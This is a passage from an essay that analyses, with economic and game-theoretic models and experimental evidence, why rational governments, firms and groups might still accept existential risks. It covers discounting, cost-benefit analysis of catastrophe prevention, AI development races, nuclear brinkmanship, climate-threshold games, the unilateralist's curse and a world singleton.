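where ρ is the discount rate. At 1% a year, this peaks after 300 years and then shrinks towards zero. All but about three millionths of the total value comes in the first 2,000 years. An agent with this discount rate would give up almost everything after that for a small gain today.

In the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, one reader gave the usual argument for exponential discounting, that people can exploit an agent who discounts in any other way. Suppose someone divides the value of a benefit by 1 + t, where t is the delay in years. This person prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, which is worth only $75 to them. But they prefer $150 in 11 years, worth $12.50 to them now, to $100 in 10 years, worth about $9. They would pay today to choose the later $150, then pay again in 10 years to switch back to the $100.

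This is a good argument against predictably changing one's mind, but it does not require a positive discount rate. An agent who gives every year the same weight also has consistent preferences, since that is exponential discounting at a rate of zero. But if the future has no end, a zero rate may make the total value of every option infinite, which makes the options hard to compare. This is a mathematical reason to use a positive rate, and it does not imply that later people matter less.

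Goetz also suggested that uncertainty may have the same effect as discounting, because the further ahead we look, the less we know about the results of our actions. This applies to most decisions; nobody can say how a new tax will affect people in the year 3000, for example. It applies much less to extinction, because we can be certain that extinction would leave nobody alive in the year 3000, though we don't know whether anyone would have been alive otherwise.

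In discussing his original argument, Goetz wrote that humanity might be saved if minds that gave the distant future equal weight could survive natural selection. He did not expect longer lifespans to be enough, and discounting helps show why. Someone who expects to live for 1,400 years instead of 40 has 35 times as much to lose without discounting, but only 1.8 times as much at a discount rate of 3%. Even without discounting, a long life makes people more careful only about gains of a fixed size. A person with 40 years left would accept a 2.4% risk of death to gain one more year, while a person with 1,400 years left would accept only 0.07%. But both would accept a risk of just under 1% to make their lives 1% better.

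### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can try to prevent catastrophes without first settling these questions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the methods US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

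The $400 billion programme mentioned earlier would include better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. If it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US transport officials value preventing one expected death at $7 million or more. At $7 million per death, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

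About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the programme would pass the test even if the benefits to later generations and the rest of the world were ignored. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits would then be more than 20 times the cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

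The weakest part of the calculation is the programme's assumed effect, which is a judgement, not a measurement. On the most cautious assumptions, the programme must lower the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to be worth its cost to living Americans. If it achieved only a tenth of the assumed 0.1-point reduction, it would not be worth that cost even with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate.

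Shulman and Thornley think a policy that gave full weight to all future generations would require extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for remote, self-sufficient colonies. Voters would not accept this. They also think the policy would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would already fund the best measures and so leave less risk for each further measure to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease spreads widely, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability cuts the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

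Cost-benefit analysis of this kind supports spending to reduce existing dangers, but it does not rule out accepting a new danger in return for a very large benefit. A government that counted only people now alive could pay for the whole programme and still follow Bostrom's model and launch a superintelligence with a 30% risk of causing extinction.

The two approaches differ most over refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but they could preserve all later generations. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would provide $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

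## Rational actors in competition and conflict

A planner who decides for the whole world can turn down a gamble and know that nobody else will take it, but countries and companies can't be sure of that. They also have a reason to accept more risk than the planner would, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Economists call this uncounted harm an externality.

Suppose a project brings an actor a gain of G but might cause a disaster with a total cost of L, and the actor counts only a share s of that cost. The actor will go ahead if the probability of disaster is

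p < G / (G + sL)

If G is 1 and L is 1,000, an actor who counts the whole loss accepts a risk of up to 0.1%. One of ten equal countries, counting only its own tenth of the loss, accepts up to 1%, and a company that counts a hundredth accepts up to 9%.

Rivalry raises these limits further, because a rival may succeed if the actor holds back. Let success be worth 1 to the actor, extinction 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e measures how much the actor would mind losing. If the rival is about to succeed safely, the actor prefers to go first whenever 1 − p > 1 − e, or p < e. An actor that considers a rival's victory a fifth as bad as extinction would accept up to a 20% risk of extinction to prevent it. If the rival's own attempt carried a 10% risk, the limit would rise to 28%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit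 risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

If a rival is certain to go ahead, and the danger is the same whoever goes first, holding back makes no one safer, so a rational actor has only the prize to consider. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this result in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Investors normally delay when a mistake could cause very large losses, but they have no reason to if the losses would be the same either way. The argument fails if one side's restraint might lead the other to stop as well.

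### When to deploy a dangerous technology

Waiting can make a technology safer, but it leaves the actor exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Damon Binder's deployment rule weighs one against the other. Let p be the risk that deploying the technology now would cause extinction, and suppose that research reduces this risk at a rate r a year. Until then the actor faces a background hazard δ, which a successful deployment would end. If the actor deploys at time t, the chance of reaching safety is

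e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t))

As in Bostrom's rule for launching a superintelligence, the actor should stop waiting once another year's danger outweighs another year's research. Here the danger of waiting is extinction instead of individual deaths, so the actor should deploy when

p < δ / (r + δ)

If r is 10%, a hazard of 0.1% a year gives a cutoff of about 1%, and a hazard of 1% a year gives a cutoff of about 9%. Humanity as a whole might face the lower hazard, but a government that fears nuclear attack might put the danger to itself at 1% a year. If deployment risk starts at 50%, this government would deploy after 17 years, while the best delay for humanity would be 39 years. Deploying that early would raise humanity's total chance of extinction from 4.8% to 10.6%.

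Sharing a safety technique can increase the danger. Suppose the government is still waiting because the deployment risk is 16%, and someone publishes a technique that halves that risk. The new risk of 8% is below the government's cutoff, so it deploys at once. If nothing else was going to change, the technique has helped, because the government would otherwise have waited nearly six years and then deployed at 9%. But suppose relations with its enemy would have unexpectedly improved after five years, cutting its hazard to 0.1%. The government would then have kept waiting until the deployment risk reached 1%, and humanity's total chance of extinction would have been 3.7% instead of 8%.

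This is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find the same effect in a model where states can choose between safer and more powerful versions of a technology. Suppose a state uses the safer version, which carries a 1% risk, because the powerful one carries a 20% risk. If researchers cut the 20% to 5%, the state may switch, which would raise the risk it faces from 1% to 5%. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, since the state would already be using the powerful version.

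### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety rational competitors give up to win. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Utilities are the same as before, with e now called enmity. When μ is high, capability matters much more than reducing safety.

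Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected utility is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ/e

To stay in front, the leader has to limit its safety to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the top two teams are equally capable, safety falls to zero.

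Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, have less reason to skimp on safety. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth ε × s × e/μ. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins, an expected loss of ε/n. These balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones.

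The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, teams are never in more danger when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they do. If teams learn about their rivals as well as themselves, the risk can rise or fall, depending on the enmity between them and the importance of skill. More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous.

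Every team in the model would prefer less risk than this. If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected utility of 1/2. When they know each other's capabilities and race, each has an expected utility of only 1/6. Neither can do better by being more careful alone, because the other would then win.

### How later models revise the result

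Even a small lead guarantees victory in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which makes cutting corners unusually tempting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter m for how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 2 and a 99% chance if m is 50. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, letting states see each other's capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Openness reduces risk when it shows a weaker state that it is too far behind to compete, and increases risk when it shows that the race is close.

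Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles his country had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

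Newer models also let rivals respond to each other during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. If racing is dangerous enough, the firms can hold each other back, because each knows that the other also wants to avoid disaster. If the danger is low, both race, and disaster is eventually certain if they never stop. This partly supports Goetz, since rational rivals keep taking the small risks.

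At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. In one example, each firm's expected profits are worth 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.34 if both race. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but a firm that slows down while its rival races does worse than if it had raced too.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines what happens when each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop racing. In the paper's main example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth about 1.2. If both know the other is rational, and each can see at once when the other stops, they stop immediately. If a firm instead takes two units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped, the outcome depends on the probability each assigns to the other being rational. Below about 9%, both race until disaster strikes. Between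 9% and 17%, they may stop or race. Above 17%, it can be worth stopping first in the hope that the other will follow.

Rationality therefore makes this race safer if rivals know about it. Better information has a less predictable effect. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If a firm needs more than 2.3 units of time to detect that the other has stopped, they can stop together. If detection takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than 0.6 units.

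In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if letting a rival achieve it first would be even worse.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the contest for the prize from the effect of each company's neglect of the danger to the others. In an illustrative scenario, three AI companies race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the contest and the rest to neglect.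 If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest's share is 44%. But Gan assumed how fast the companies would race and then set the strength of the contest to match, so these shares are not independent evidence of what drives real companies.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition changes how people treat risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Their unsafe choices depended partly on their attitudes to risk, but also on early habits, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind. However, an unsafe choice raised only the participant's own risk of a setback, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat dangers to everyone.

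### Creating a shared danger on purpose

The danger in a technology race is a by-product of haste, but in nuclear brinkmanship states create it deliberately. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a rational state might do this. Nobody would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, since carrying out the threat would destroy its own country too. But the government can credibly take a step that slightly raises the chance of an accidental war, and leave the other side to decide whether to give way. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the American blockade brought American and Soviet ships close together, and a clash between them could have escalated.

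A danger can put pressure on an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that one of them might start a war by mistake. The authorisation could have helped the United States win a war, but because he kept it secret, it could not have deterred the Soviet Union from going to war.

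The political scientist Robert Powell analysed brinkmanship as a contest of resolve. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 1 to a state, giving way is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −99. The state would accept up to a 1% risk of war if it knew that its rival would then give way. A rival that valued the prize half as much would accept only about 0.5%. If both knew these limits, the less determined state would give way at the start, and neither would run any risk.

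The danger arises when rational states do not know each other's limits. Suppose two states would each accept at most a 1% risk of war to win a prize, and each escalation adds a 0.1% risk. Escalating is worthwhile for a state if it sees more than about a 10% chance that its rival will then give way. The same calculation applies after ten escalations, because the risks already taken are in the past. The two states can therefore run a total risk of 2% or 3%, more than either would have accepted at the start. Even if the average crisis carried only a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, one crisis every decade would bring a 39% chance of such a war within a thousand years.

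### Why rational states still fight

Goetz considered but rejected the hope that people might stop having conflicts. There is a good argument for that hope, because war is wasteful. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting.

Suppose two countries, Strongland and Weakville, dispute territory worth 100. Each would lose 10 by going to war, and Strongland has an 80% chance of winning. The countries and the odds come from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. If they fight, Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both than war.

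Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may still fail to reach such a deal. One is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose a secret weapon gives Strongland a 95% chance of winning, but Weakville thinks the chance is 70%. Strongland will not accept less than 85, and Weakville will not offer more than 80. Strongland could reveal the weapon, but Weakville might then find a defence against it. If Strongland merely claimed to have one, Weakville would have little reason to believe it, because Strongland would gain from saying so whether or not it was true.

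The other reason is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose both countries know that Weakville will soon have a weapon that cuts Strongland's chance of winning from 80% to 30%. Weakville will then never need to leave Strongland more than 40, but Strongland can expect 70 if it attacks now. Weakville could promise not to use its new strength, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment problems explain some wars better than private information does, since private information often explains long wars poorly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems could also lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

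Greater rationality would still prevent some wars. *The puzzle of war* lists irrational leaders among the causes of conflict, alongside private information and commitment problems. Leaders with better judgement would be less likely to overestimate their strength and go to war as a result. But they would still have secrets and face rivals whose power was growing. To prevent the remaining wars, they would need ways to verify claims and enforce promises.

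### Deterrence

Some people reply that rationality has already made the world safer through nuclear deterrence. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war instead of 10, neither could gain by fighting over territory worth 100, even if it was sure to win. Secret weapons and shifts in power would matter much less, since they could change the value of a country's share of the territory by at most 100. Deterrence also depends on rationality, because a threat of retaliation works only on leaders who care about the consequences and understand them.

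The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, despite decades of hostility. *The puzzle of war* gives nuclear deterrence as one reason large wars between states have become rarer, though not impossible. If deterrence also makes governments feel safer, Binder's rule implies they should be more patient with other dangerous technologies.

Nuclear deterrence can make wars rarer and still raise existential risk. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 20% chance each decade of a war that kills 50 million people, and that with them there would be a 1% chance of a war that kills 500 million. Deterrence would halve the expected deaths, from 10 million a decade to 5 million. But if one in ten of the nuclear wars also permanently destroyed civilisation, there would be a 9.5% chance of losing it within a thousand years, a risk that would not exist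 without nuclear weapons.

The historical record is too short to show how well deterrence works. Rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would have been 93%. At 1% a year, it would still have been 46%.

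## Rational agents who coordinate

In races and nuclear crises, rational rivals can create more danger than any of them wants. If they could agree to hold back, and trust one another to do it, greater rationality would make the world safer. The difficulty of reaching and trusting such an agreement depends on what each rival would gain by breaking it.

### Dilemmas and thresholds

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), uses these payoffs:

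| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| You defect | You get $5 | You get $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Economists usually describe negotiations over greenhouse gases the same way, because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

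Barrett (2013) showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that countries' incentives change if disaster strikes at a known threshold. Suppose ten countries must make 100 units of emissions cuts in total to avoid a disaster, and nine have made ten units each. The last country then decides whether the disaster happens. It will make the remaining cuts if they cost it less than the disaster would.

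Ten units each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Doing nothing is also a Nash equilibrium if no country can prevent the disaster alone. But every country prefers the safe equilibrium, so they only need to agree to aim for it, and none has to act against its own interests.

### Groups saving towards a target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which groups of six students played a game without being able to talk to each other. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the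 version of the game.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone contributes €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 |

Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, while nearly all the groups facing lower risks failed. Players facing a 10% risk had a good reason not to contribute, since keeping their money was worth more on average. At 90%, failure left everybody worse off, and Barrett thinks groups failed mainly because the players could not communicate.

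In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

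Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Ten more groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them succeeded.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In the remaining groups, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the players had bought their chips. Each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Such a chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer (1% of €15, plus €0.05) and ten times as much, €2, to the group. An expensive chip cost €1, so buying one helped the group but left the buyer worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

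| Threshold | Loss | Average proposal | Average total pledge | Average number bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Players who did not know the threshold made higher proposals and pledges than the others but bought only about half as many chips. Of their 20 groups, 16 had no chance of avoiding the disaster. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. If a group had bought 200 chips, each member would have finished with €30, compared with an average of €16 if nobody had bought any.

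The payoffs also determine how precise a forecast must be for a player to gain by buying an expensive chip. If the possible thresholds cover a range of w chips, an expensive chip within that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only if w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the range was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide, but 40% of groups did when it was 10.

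Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the ten-round game with 240 people, using dollars and adding pledges. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% of groups contributed at least $120.

Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of them reached $120. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the warned groups reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety for $2 more per player than $120.

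These students stood to lose a few euros or dollars, and uncertainty is less of an obstacle when the potential loss is larger. If the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had been €150, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with a range of 100. In the extreme case Barrett describes, making a catastrophe even slightly less likely is worth any cost, so each country would do everything it could, whatever the others did.

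Countries might therefore cooperate more readily against extinction than the students did. But many existential risks have no obvious threshold. The risk of an accident with an engineered virus, for example, rises a little with each laboratory that works on one. Each laboratory's precautions reduce the total risk slightly, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Conditional commitments

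A group can also change the payoffs by making each member's promise depend on what the others do. Barrett applies this to the game with a €120 target and a 90% risk. Under his treaty, each of the six players contributes €20 and keeps €20. If one player leaves, the other five reduce their combined contribution to €84.

The player who left can then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which also has an expected value of €4. Barrett assumes this player pays. The others then keep €23.20 each. Leaving the treaty reduces a player's payoff from €20 to €4, so nobody leaves.

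This works only if the player who is thinking of leaving believes that the other five will stop at €84. Without a binding treaty, the player has reason to doubt that, because if the player left and refused to pay, the other five would do better to contribute the whole €120 and keep €16 each than to accept a 90% chance of losing everything. Barrett relies on the principle of international law that treaties bind the countries that join them, but rival states often cannot make that kind of promise credible.

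Trade restrictions can make leaving costly without putting everyone in danger. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. A country that would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by letting others do the work will want to join if it expects the others to join. Governments must also be able to see who is complying, which is easier for trade in chemicals than for secret research.

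### What players need to know about each other

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people who all follow it successfully achieve its aims less well than if none of them had. Self-interest is self-defeating in this sense in the prisoner's dilemma. Parfit did not think this refuted self-interest as a theory of rationality, because it is meant to guide individuals, not groups.

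Ordinary morality faces a similar problem. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit thought this was a more serious objection to ordinary morality, which is supposed to work for a group. Governments that put their own citizens first can end up in the same position. If both parents cared equally about both children, their aims would not conflict, and each would only need to know what the other planned to do.

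Hofstadter thought that even selfish players would cooperate if they were rational enough. Each player knows that the others are equally rational and face the same choice. If reasoning leads to one correct answer, they will all reach it, just as schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 all get 39. So they will either all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating is better for all of them. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational.

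The usual objection is that your choice doesn't affect anyone else's, so you will get more by defecting whatever the other players have decided. Hofstadter replies that a player persuaded by this argument should expect the others to be persuaded too.

Even if one accepts his reply, the players must be very similar for cooperation to be the better choice. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. With the payoffs above, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better only if q is above about 71%. Superrational players must also know that the others are superrational, that the others know this about them, and so on.

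Hofstadter tested the idea on 20 friends he considered very bright. Each made a single choice that applied to their games with all 19 others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. The cooperators also disappointed him, because they cooperated for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international magazine as a defector.

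Lack of trust can prevent cooperation even when nobody can gain by cheating. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined 20 people who each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is at least a 10% chance that all the other 19 will too. So a player who thinks each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pushing should push.

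A slight doubt can grow, because each player realises that the others share it and know that everyone else does. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would fall into it faster. A group of less clever people who never thought of it might all get their $1,000.

### Intelligence and deliberation

Selfish players can cooperate without being superrational if they expect to meet again and see that defecting would lose them more later than it gains them now. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and anyone who defects expects the other player to defect from then on. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the expected total from cooperating in every round is 3/(1 − d), while defecting now brings 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is better if d is above 50%.

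Intelligence seems to help people coordinate. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compared groups of people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run, and the effect was strong in games that involved a trade-off between short-run gains and long-run losses.

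Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners they knew to be less intelligent. The disclosure also disrupted coordination in a game where both players wanted to agree but preferred different outcomes. The more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

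Repeated games are a good model of an arms treaty, because a country that cheats one year can expect others to retaliate the next. The model fits poorly when a gamble might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to retaliate if it did. Cooperation on existential risk therefore has to rely on punishing earlier steps, such as building a forbidden weapon.

Some researchers have suspected that deliberation makes people more selfish in one-off games. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that members of anonymous groups of four contributed more to a common project if they had to decide quickly. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment. Among people who kept to the time limits, those who had to decide quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more, compared with 15 in the original study.

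But comparing only those people is misleading, because people who meet a short deadline may differ from those who miss it in ways that also affect generosity. When the *Registered Replication Report* included everyone, it found no evidence that time pressure made people cooperate more. These experiments give little reason to fear that careful thought undermines cooperation, though they don't show that it helps either.

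### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want what is best for humanity can still cause a disaster if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a group of scientists must decide whether to publish a discovery that could help people make a biological weapon. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each scientist has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. If there are N scientists and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

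1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each scientist independently has a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 41% with five scientists and 88% with 20. The person who acts is the one who most overestimates the benefits, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues mention a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but this one release was enough to start a plague.

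One remedy is to share information before anyone acts, but people may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Another is to change who decides. The following table assumes that each of five people has a 10% chance of misjudging any project, whether it is good or bad.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project does not |
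|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen person | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone to agree lets one mistaken person block a project that would protect humanity, such as deflecting an asteroid. Majority voting works well here because the five people make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty report, the chance of error would be 10% whichever rule they used.

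Rational people can reduce the problem even if they cannot communicate. Each should reason that their decision matters only if nobody else acts, which would mean that everyone else was less optimistic. In one example, the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. If only one person can act, they should go ahead with any project whose estimated value is positive. With two people, each should act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only when it is above 1.

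This takes more calculation than most people can manage, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to existing laws or to a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. They agreed on guidelines the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California.

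A vote among people able to act may still be biased, because people who thought a technology too dangerous may never have learned to use it. The vote also leaves out most of the people it affects, which for an existential risk means almost everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would probably have objected. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

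The historical record is a reasonable guide to leaks and scientific controversies but not to extinction, because no one would have survived to record an action that caused it.

### Risks that everyone accepts

Rational agents who coordinate can avoid risks that none of them wants, but they will still take a risk that they all think is worth taking. If six players in the game with a 10% risk of loss cared only about their average winnings and could sign a binding treaty, they would agree not to contribute.

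If the ten countries described earlier decided together and gave each country equal weight, they would reject every project, because a 1% gain for one country is an average gain of only 0.1%, too little to justify a 0.5% risk of extinction. But if a project raised every country's utility by 1% for the same risk, all ten would vote for it.

If such projects kept coming, the countries would accept each one. They would have a 61% chance of surviving 100 projects and a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000. Goetz's argument can therefore apply even to agents who coordinate perfectly. As the growth models showed, the argument fails if further gains become worth too little to justify the risk, but in that case the agents' values protect them.

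Coordination can create new risks, since countries that pool their money can afford dangerous projects that none could pay for alone. An agreement also protects only the people whose interests the negotiators take into account. Future generations cannot negotiate, so rational people alive today could agree unanimously to a gamble that is good for them and terrible for everyone who would have come later.

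### A single world decision-maker

A singleton is a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. It could stop races and prevent anyone from acting alone. In one of the growth simulations, humanity was much more likely to survive forever under a single planner than under ten countries that each chose their own policies. But a singleton would still take any risk it considered worthwhile, as that planner did.

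Goetz objects that creating a singleton is hard to undo, so people should put it off for nearly as long as possible. He sees no reason not to wait at least a few thousand years. If the chance of extinction is three in a million per century, waiting 1,000 years adds a risk of only 0.003%. If a singleton might become a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, and taking 1,000 years to design it well would lower the chance of that by one percentage point, waiting would clearly be better.

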